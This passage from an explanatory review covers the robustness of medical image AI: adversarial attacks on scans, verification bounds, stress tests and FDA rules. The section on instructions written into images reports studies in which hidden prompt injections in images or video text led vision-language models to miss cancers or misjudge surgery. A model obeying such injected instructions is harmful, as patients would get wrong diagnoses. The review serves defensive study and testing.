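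These attacks altered stored data. For *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues built a device that injects the disturbance into a heart monitor's sensor readings. The device changed the diagnosis in only three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma et al., 2019) reports that classifiers for eye, chest and skin images are more vulnerable to attack than classifiers for ordinary photographs. It also reports that simple detectors could tell attacked medical images from clean ones, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result gives no assurance against an attacker who knows about the detector.

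### Mammograms with the cancer removed

An attacker can also change what the image shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained generative adversarial networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to erase it from mammograms of women with cancer. In this method, one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

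The classifier was mediocre, detecting 44 of 74 real cancers and correctly clearing 319 of 364 normal images. Forgeries that erased the cancer changed its output on 42 of those 44 cancer images, and forgeries that added a cancer changed it on 209 of the 319 normal images. Across both groups, the forgeries fooled the classifier in 69.1% of cases, the paper's headline figure.

"Fooled" may be the wrong word here, because "no cancer" is the correct reading if the cancer has been removed from the image, as with the head scan whose bleeding was erased. Nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis, so it is unclear how many of the forgeries would have changed their diagnoses.

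The researchers tested whether five breast radiologists could recognise forged images. On 436 images, half of them forged, the radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the forgeries and accepted between 61% and 100% of the real images. After studying 100 forgeries side by side with the originals, two radiologists got better at spotting forgeries and two stayed about the same, while the least experienced radiologist's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%. In practice, a radiologist would also have the patient's earlier mammograms and notes, which should make forgery harder.

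### What an attack result proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the correct label on every image in the perturbation set. Nobody can usually measure it exactly. But attacks can miss faults and verifiers can fail to prove true properties, so their results bound it from opposite sides:

proved share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a developer runs several attacks, an image counts as surviving only if all of them fail.

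For the three classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues attacked with full access, the upper bound on robust accuracy at that ε was 0%, so the true value was also 0% and a verifier could add nothing. The bounds are also close for the 28 × 28 medical thumbnails that DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used. There, α,β-CROWN proved 206 of 320 properties and refuted 111, so between 64.4% and 65.3% of the properties are true. The CIFAR-100 competition problems yielded 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples out of 200, so the share could be anywhere from 50% to 85.5%. For a hardened network of clinical size, a developer will often have only the upper bound and won't know how far below it the true value is.

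### Pathology slides and the case for transformers

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, asked whether the type of network affects robustness to attack. They trained a convolutional network (a ResNet) and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides. They used slides from 897 patients for training and slides from 249 patients in another collection for testing.

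The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the network scores a random case of a given type above a random case of another type. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the network ranks every pair in the wrong order. "Hardened" networks were trained on attacked images, a method described below.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
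|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, hardened | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, hardened | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust" and that pathology should adopt them, but their results support a weaker claim. At the three attack strengths in the table, PGD changed the ordinary ResNet's labels for individual image tiles 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as the ordinary transformer's. The hardened ResNet has a higher AUROC than the hardened transformer in every column.

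The values of ε are also extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, and saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. At ε = 0.1, PGD changed the label of 64% of tiles for the ordinary ResNet and 61% for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared.

Even the 64% looks too low. At ε = 0.0015 the attack had already succeeded on half of the tiles, and a ball 67 times as wide should contain a counterexample for nearly all of them, as a ball of radius 0.02 did for Finlayson's classifiers. The attacks were probably missing many counterexamples at this strength. AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that includes a version of PGD, did slightly worse than PGD alone on the ordinary ResNet at ε = 0.0015, which also suggests missed counterexamples. These success rates are therefore lower limits on how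 often each network can fail, and the true rates may be much higher.

A newer attack further weakens the case for transformers. Pathology laboratories increasingly use foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of slides to turn an image into a list of features for a small classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked seven of these models, all transformers, with one fixed noise pattern. They computed the pattern in about 13 minutes from 900 images and a single model, UNI2-h, by making each altered image's features as different as possible from the original's.

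Adding that pattern to new images reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine tissue types from 97.4% to 12.3%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. The pattern also worked on models the researchers had not used to make it. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5%, and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. Two convolutional networks also lost accuracy. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the seven models.

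The harm was smaller for an assistant that answers questions about whole slides. A pattern made for its own image encoder reduced its accuracy across all tasks from 54.2% to 49.1%. However, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on one clinically important question, whether a tumour carries oestrogen receptors.

### Weak attacks make a defence look strong

Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel then normally has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The network appears perfectly resistant at ε = 0.4, even though the counterexample (0.6, 0) passes through the rounding unchanged and still gets the wrong label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient.

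Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quickly broke a series of promising defences that relied on gradient obfuscation.

The pathology models show how a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. When Wang and colleagues made their pattern with FGSM, UNI2-h kept an accuracy of 67.2%. Relying on that result alone would have overestimated its resistance more than fivefold.

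They then tested a plausible defence, blurring each image to smooth out the fine noise. Blurring largely restored accuracy against the original pattern, but the researchers judged the loss of image quality clinically unacceptable. When they recomputed the pattern to account for the blur, accuracy dropped sharply again in all seven models. A more elaborate defence, which adds trained extra inputs to the transformer, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and reduced Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

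Detectors have the same weakness, and they also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained a small detector that caught 99.66% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. If one image in 100,000 were attacked, the laboratory would investigate about 1,300 clean images for each real attack. These figures apply to the kind of noise the detector was trained on. An attacker could also include the detector in the search, just as the researchers included the blur.

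A defence therefore needs testing by somebody who knows how it works and is trying to break it.

### What adversarial training buys

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Adversarial training looks for weights w that solve

minimise over w: the average over training images of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The program can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so it uses PGD to find an altered version of each image with high loss and trains on that. A PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten of them makes training take roughly eleven times as long. Adversarial training makes the attacks fail more often, but it doesn't raise a provable lower bound as the verifiable training described earlier does.

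The gain can be large within the set used for training. For kidney cancer, the training raised the ResNet's AUROC under the strongest of the three attacks from 0.429 to 0.932 and lowered its AUROC on clean images by only 0.006. The results were worse for the harder task of distinguishing two types of stomach cancer. The clean AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.754, and the AUROC under the same attack rose from 0.000 to 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

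Training a network against one set of perturbations can make it easier to fool with another. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also used AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image without adding noise. At its highest setting, it succeeded on 55.8% of tiles with the ordinary ResNet and 75.8% with the adversarially trained one. For the transformer, adversarial training raised the rate from 45.1% to 64.4%.

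Average accuracy on unaltered images is also not enough to judge whether the accuracy lost to robust training is acceptable. Tramèr and colleagues found that robust training made digit classifiers ignore changes that people could see, and a medical network could similarly start to miss the faintest lesions while its average accuracy barely changed. A manufacturer would have to test performance on early and subtle disease separately. Finlayson and colleagues call the tradeoff an ethical question, since the hospital would be accepting more wrong diagnoses every day to protect against an attack that may never come. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) offers a common benchmark for adversarially trained diagnosis models, so they can at least be compared under the same conditions.

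### Instructions written into an image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. An attacker can manipulate them without computing gradients, through prompt injection, by placing an instruction in the material the model is asked to read. The model may then follow it as if it came from the doctor.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models from 2024 on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT scans, ultrasound, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 simulated attacks, the researchers told the model to overlook the cancer through an instruction injected into the text request, the image itself, or an image shown just before it.

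| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Injected text that was too faint or too small for a person to easily notice was about as effective as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Asking the models to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing its attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Having a second copy of the model check the first answer didn't protect the other three models. Every image contained a cancer, so the study didn't test whether an injection could make a model report a cancer that isn't there.

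In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short surgical video clips. The eight kinds of task included spotting a needle left in the body and judging whether it is safe to cut. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% accuracy to 45% with a misleading text request and to 50% with misleading text on screen throughout the clip. Under the same attacks, OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 21% and 24%. On-screen text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

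A false on-screen message that there was bleeding cut the accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5-VL, from 70% to 3% on ten clips without bleeding. On clips with real bleeding, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. These differences are rough because each group had only ten clips, and newer models may behave differently.

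Verification is of little use here so far. Very faint text lies inside a small L-infinity ball, so a robustness proof would cover it, but the verifiers in the earlier sections already have difficulty with transformers of two or three layers. Such a proof would not cover clearly visible text, which lies outside any ball small enough to be medically sensible.

### Whether anyone would attack a medical classifier

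Finlayson and colleagues argue that money would tempt people to attack medical models. They describe a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might respond to such fraud by paying for surgery only if a network confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. A dishonest doctor could then add invisible noise to borderline images, where even an expert reviewer couldn't say that the network was wrong. A drug company could alter trial images so that a network measures tumours as smaller, and an insurer could alter images to hide disease and avoid paying for treatment. The paper labels all of these attack scenarios hypothetical.

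One objection is that fraudsters have simpler methods. The Florida dermatologist did not need a neural network, and some doctors inflate their bills by choosing better-paid codes. Someone who can alter an image on a hospital's computers can perhaps alter the written report too. A fraudster could also submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma.

Finlayson and colleagues answer the last point by arguing that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with all previous submissions. This check would catch a swapped image but not the patient's own image with added noise. This is a good reply where insurers run such checks, but it doesn't address the other simple frauds.

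Attacks are also harder when a doctor reads the image. Zhou and colleagues note in the mammogram study that added noise leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist may notice that the network's answer doesn't match the image. This protection weakens when doctors trust the device too much and disappears when no doctor reads the image, which US regulators first allowed for an eye-disease system in April 2018.

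None of the papers in this section describes a real attack on a clinic. This is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it seems, because a successful one would leave a normal-looking image and a diagnosis that could pass for an ordinary error. Still, the case that gradient attacks are a practical threat rests only on motive and feasibility. Prompt injection is more worrying because it requires no mathematics or knowledge of the model's weights. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images on discs from outside clinics, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a request on its way to the model.

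Hashing is a better defence against tampering with stored images than a robust network. The scanner can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any pixel changes, and store it securely. Software can then recompute the code before the network runs and compare the two, which detects noise of any size. Hashing can't detect a patch stuck to the camera lens or a disturbance injected into a sensor. A later section covers it with the wider cybersecurity duties.

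Many researchers answer doubts about realism by saying that attacks measure how sensitive a network is even when nobody is attacking, which is partly right. A successful attack shows that the network's answer depends on faint detail that a doctor would ignore. Han and colleagues suggest that people read heart traces more reliably because they use coarse features, such as the time between beats. But the precise noise pattern of a gradient attack almost never arises by chance, and random noise of equal strength had almost no effect on the pathology models. A network with a robust accuracy of 0% may therefore work well for years in a clinic where nobody attacks it.

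The reply is much stronger when the search covers only changes that clinics produce, such as the brightness shifts that changed labels on the thumbnail chest X-rays. An attack over exposure, contrast or smooth scanner effects has few values to search, so it can be nearly exhaustive. Any fault it finds could also affect a patient without anyone intending harm.

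## Stress tests with realistic changes

A stress test runs a classifier on inputs chosen or altered to expose failures that an ordinary test set would miss. The tester uses changes that occur in clinics, such as a new scanner, a tilted photograph or a rare form of the disease, rather than searching for the worst-case pixel pattern. There is no consensus on what stress testing should include, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a review of AI testing in animal medicine.

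D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a stratified test, the tester splits an ordinary test set into groups, such as skin types, and compares the results between groups. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as a camera not used in training. In a contrastive test, the tester changes one thing in an image and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

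### A pneumonia network in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
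|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The best-known result is that the network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the network did no worse in Indiana than it did at NIH or Mount Sinai separately.

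Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Among all possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled collection, about 73% have the pneumonia X-ray from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A program that ignored the image and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

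The network could easily learn which hospital an X-ray came from. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

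| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but that gain disappeared in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but in the most unequal sets the gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance.

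Even a good AUROC in a new hospital can hide a problem, because it measures only how well the network ranks patients. Zech and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each test set so that the network would find 95% of the cases in that set. A hospital that installs a finished device usually has no labelled cases it could use to choose a new cut-off.

Declines like these are common. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published tests on outside data showed lower performance, and AUROC fell by at least 0.10 in about a quarter of them. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, reports that 13 of 16 guideline documents covered testing on outside or independent data.

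### MRI scans from other machines

A change of scanner affects MRI more than CT because MRI has no standard brightness scale like CT's Hounsfield units. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) includes networks that outline the prostate and the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Their Dice scores were above 80% on scans from the collection used for training but fell significantly on scans from other collections. But software could recognise the unfamiliar MRI scans much more easily than unfamiliar chest CTs, so a hospital might at least be warned.

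*How Reliable Are Out-of-Distribution Generalization Methods for Medical Image Segmentation?* (Sanner, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) compared several training methods designed to prevent such drops. In tests on hippocampus segmentation, none worked reliably in every experiment, although one beat an ordinary U-Net in most of them.

Testers can also damage clean scans in controlled ways. In an experiment labelled ROOD-MRI, *MID* (2026) adds ghost images, noise or the effects of patient movement to prostate scans at three levels of severity. The network receives two kinds of MRI image for each patient, but the experiment damages only one kind, so the damage is probably milder than in a scan where the patient moved throughout.

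The purpose was to test a way of monitoring a network without new expert outlines. The method compares a group of new scans, and the network's outlines of them, with a reference group of clean scans outlined by experts. A hospital could use it to detect that a scanner's results have drifted as a group, but not to identify which patient has a bad outline.

### Equal test scores, different networks

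The pneumonia network learned its shortcut because using the hospital to make predictions improved its score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case, a dermatology network that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious moles. But they argue that networks can also fail when a shortcut doesn't improve the score.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these networks the manufacturer gets is then largely a matter of chance. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary photographs, on which they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy on unaltered test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it was 19.7%, with a standard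 deviation of 2.4 points.

Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' AUROC varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller sample would not fully explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. On images from the new camera type, predictions made with 80% confidence could therefore be correct at different rates depending on which of the two networks a clinic had received.

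The evidence from ten skin networks is weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the difference for three of the four types D'Amour and colleagues checked. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, and four independent checks would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. They describe the skin results as exploratory.

The result of a stress test applies to the trained network that was tested, not to the method that produced it. Certified robustness similarly varied between random seeds in the experiments by Le and Cao.

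### A second photograph of the same mole

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from harmless moles failed several simple tests.

Clinics often photograph a mole more than once, from different angles or distances. In one collection of images sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis, 79 moles or melanomas had more than one photograph. For 24 of them (30%), the network's answer depended on which photograph it was given. Rotating or flipping the image, or changing its brightness or contrast, changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions in the same collection. Across all the collections, such edits led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

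Some inconsistency is unavoidable when a program turns a probability into a yes or no. The edits typically changed the predicted probability of melanoma by only about 0.014, so many of the changed answers were presumably borderline, and a dermatologist might waver on those too. Still, 30% is a lot for two photographs taken at the same visit. Training the network on the same kinds of edits had not made it immune to them.

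Young and colleagues averaged the network's answers over several altered copies of each image, but this did not improve its AUROC. The averaging may still have made the answers more consistent, which AUROC does not measure.

The researchers also tested the network on 1,650 images of two skin conditions that were missing from its training data. Its confidence that these were melanomas was as high as it was for real melanomas. The network could output only two labels, so it could not report that a lesion was neither. The researchers could not test performance on darker skin because most patients in the study were older and white.

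### Subgroups behind a good average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that finds hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. The network detected 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone (81 cases) and 90.0% of subtle ones (38 cases). The subtle fractures matter most because doctors need the least help with obvious ones.

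A more dangerous example involves collapsed lungs. Doctors treat them by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In a public collection, 80% of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Another copy of CheXNet had an AUROC for collapsed lungs of 0.87 overall and 0.94 with a drain, but only 0.77 without one, when patients had not yet been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. A doctor can label every subgroup in advance, which is slow and limited to the subgroups the doctor thinks of. A doctor can instead look through the network's errors for a pattern, as happened with the drains. Software can also cluster the images by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. Clustering worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in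 the low-error cluster. For X-rays of arms and legs, it failed to separate the subgroups on which the network did poorly.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore differences between scanners, so its internal features may be a poor place to look for those differences. Splitting patients by recorded facts, such as age and sex, also misses differences in the image signal that are not recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that dangerous subgroups may not match the records developers have, and presents a method for finding subgroups when those records are missing.

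Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues went beyond subgroups in a later study of hip fractures, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They compared a network with five radiologists, tested it on X-rays from another hospital, and then audited its errors. The network's overall results were excellent, but it made worrying mistakes on patients with unusual anatomy, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that the audit also found lower sensitivity at the cut-off chosen in advance. Choosing a new cut-off for every test set, as the pneumonia study did, would have hidden that problem.

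### Editing one feature of an X-ray

Some combinations of findings are too rare to test with real patients. In one collection, only 16 test X-rays showed a chest drain but no collapsed lung. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) made 628 more by editing the collapsed lung out of other X-rays and leaving the drain in place.

Their tool uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays and their descriptions. The user marks one region to change and another to keep, and describes the desired result in words. The program adds noise to the X-ray and removes it in small steps, following the description only inside the first region. After every step, it restores the second region. The rest of the image may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

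The researchers applied this to two known shortcuts. The first was the markers and framing of the X-rays, which a network could use to tell which patients had COVID-19 because all the X-rays with the disease came from one collection and all those without it from another. The second was the chest drain. For each shortcut, they compared a network that could learn it with a control network whose training discouraged it from doing so.

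| Network | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy after editing out the disease |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, with shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, control | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, with shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, control | 93.7% | 81.7% |

On the ordinary test sets, the network with the shortcut scored much higher than the control on COVID-19 and about the same on collapsed lungs. A manufacturer who looked only at those scores could easily have picked the worse network in both cases.

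The controls matter because an editing program can leave traces of the disease or add flaws of its own. If it had done so often, the control networks should have failed too. But the COVID-19 control is wrong about a quarter of the time even on real images, so it can't rule out some bad edits. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in performance on edited images does not necessarily predict performance on real ones. I would treat such a drop as a strong reason to collect real cases, not an estimate of the error rate.

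### Models that answer without looking

Vision-language models need different tests because they may get the right answer without using the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions after removing the image, reordering the options, replacing the wrong options or swapping in a misleading image.

Without the image, scores fell steeply on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but stayed stable on those from the medical journal *JAMA*, so many of the *JAMA* questions must be answerable from the text alone. This is mainly a fault in the test rather than in the models, since doctors also learn a great deal from a patient's history. But a high score on those questions is weak evidence of how well a model reads images, even for newer models.

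Other results point to faults in the models. The order of the options has no medical meaning, so it should not affect the answer. Small substitutions in the images also led the best models to confidently choose wrong answers.

### Whether resistance to noise carries over to new hospitals

A network that resists attacks or artificial noise may still cope poorly with new scanners and patients, judging by results on ordinary photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many networks on artificially altered photographs and on new photographs from different sources. Robustness to the artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural ones. The only approach that helped with several natural shifts was training on more varied data.

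The medical studies described above fit this pattern, although none measures the relationship directly. Training on rotated and brightened images did not make the skin networks consistent across photographs. In pathology, hardening networks against one attack made them easier to fool with another.

Varied training data may also help. The pneumonia network trained on two hospital systems had the highest AUROC in Indiana, though with 39 cases the difference could be chance. In the *RadEdit* study, when the researchers added a pacemaker to the X-rays, a lung-outlining network trained on patients with a range of diseases lost 8.2 points of Dice, while one trained on mostly healthy patients lost 12.4. But adding hospitals can backfire if their disease rates differ widely, as the engineered training sets showed.

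The two kinds of test can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network detects pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and another from faint shadows in the lung. The token is large and bright, so changing each pixel by one grey level can't hide it, and a verifier might prove the first network robust on every test image. The second network could fail the same test because the shadows are faint. In a hospital that uses different tokens, the first network would be useless and the second might work well. Good results in ten hospitals, however, would not show that a network resists someone who alters images on purpose.

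### A procedure for hospitals and manufacturers

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose that manufacturers and users share responsibility for looking for errors. Their methods include exploring known errors, testing subgroups and adversarial testing. Together with the studies above, their proposal suggests the following procedure.

1. Doctors, technicians and engineers list the hazards, going through each step from the patient's arrival to the doctor's decision.
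2. For each hazard, they collect real cases or write a transformation that imitates it.
3. They fix a pass mark for each test before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough.
4. They run the tests and search for the worst subgroup, using patient records, a review of errors and clustering.
5. Doctors who have not seen the network's answers judge the failures. If a blurred X-ray no longer shows the fracture, the network was not at fault for missing it.
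6. They repeat the tests after every update, and at intervals even without one.

For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, part of the plan might look like this. The pass marks are invented.

| Hazard | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Labelled X-rays from that scanner, with the existing cut-off | Finds at least 90% of cases |
| No chest drain yet | Real X-rays with and without a drain | Finds at least 90% in each group |
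| Slight tilt or change of exposure | Altered copies of each test X-ray | Same answer for at least 98% of patients |
| Wrong kind of image | X-rays of other body parts | Software rejects at least 99% |

Another invented example shows why the fourth step is necessary. A test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, and the classifier finds 950 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. Of the 50 patients whose collapse is small, it finds only 35, or 70%.

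| Group | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small collapse | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| All others | 950 | 915 | 35 | 96.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Small collapses make up 5% of the cases and 30% of the misses. Even if the classifier had missed all 50 of them, its overall sensitivity would have been 91.5%, enough to pass a 90% threshold. With its actual miss rates, its sensitivity would be about 88% in a hospital where small collapses make up 30% of cases.

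The search for a worst subgroup can also raise false alarms. Suppose a classifier really finds 95% of cases in every group, and the testers examine 40 separate groups of ten patients. In three or four of the groups, it will probably miss at least two patients and appear to have a sensitivity of 80% or less. The testers should check any suspicious group again with new patients. They can seek out patients from that group, since a stress test does not need to contain each group in its natural proportion.

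The doctors' judgement also affects what happens next. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that, on X-rays of arms and legs, the system did worse for patients with worn joints, but they considered this unlikely to matter because worn joints are rarely urgent. A missed collapsed lung, by contrast, can kill. Liu says in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that staff can withdraw the system if the failures are serious.

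A network needs retesting even if it stays the same, because a good score may not last even within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. The collection periods overlapped, so the passage of time may not explain the whole drop.

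### Hazards nobody listed

A stress test covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. Pérez-García and colleagues had to guess each shortcut before they could edit X-rays to reveal it. They were able to choose the chest drain because earlier researchers had noticed the problem.

Zech and colleagues came across one hazard by accident. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays with 100% accuracy. When the researchers looked at the images, they discovered that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could have used these differences as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia within a single hospital.

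Testing in another hospital exposes a classifier to hazards that nobody listed, but only those that occur there. Hazards can also combine, and a list of ten contains 45 pairs. A classifier that copes with a new scanner and with a tilted patient separately may still fail when the two occur together. Once the device is in use, doctors can report errors that reveal further hazards, but by then a patient has had the wrong result.

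## What regulators ask for and what approved devices have shown

A manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before it can sell most medical classifiers. None of the main American, European and international texts on medical AI requires a mathematical proof about a neural network. Regulators are closer to expecting adversarial testing, partly through cybersecurity rules and most clearly in a US proposal that is not yet policy.

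### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three routes to market for medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

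The FDA publishes guidance on what to submit. Guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way.

Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer of AI software can ask the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then retrain the network within the plan without a new application. Since retraining voids every certificate, the plan could include a rule that a new version is released only if a verifier certifies at least 80% of a fixed set of test images, though the FDA doesn't ask for such a rule.

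In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The threats listed in its cybersecurity section include inputs crafted to make a model err. Device companies objected that the draft focuses on complex AI and neglects simpler systems, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The cybersecurity rules are stricter because some of them are law. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's final cybersecurity guidance also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. Testers may find that an intruder can alter stored X-rays, but they don't normally compute the pixel pattern that would fool the neural network.

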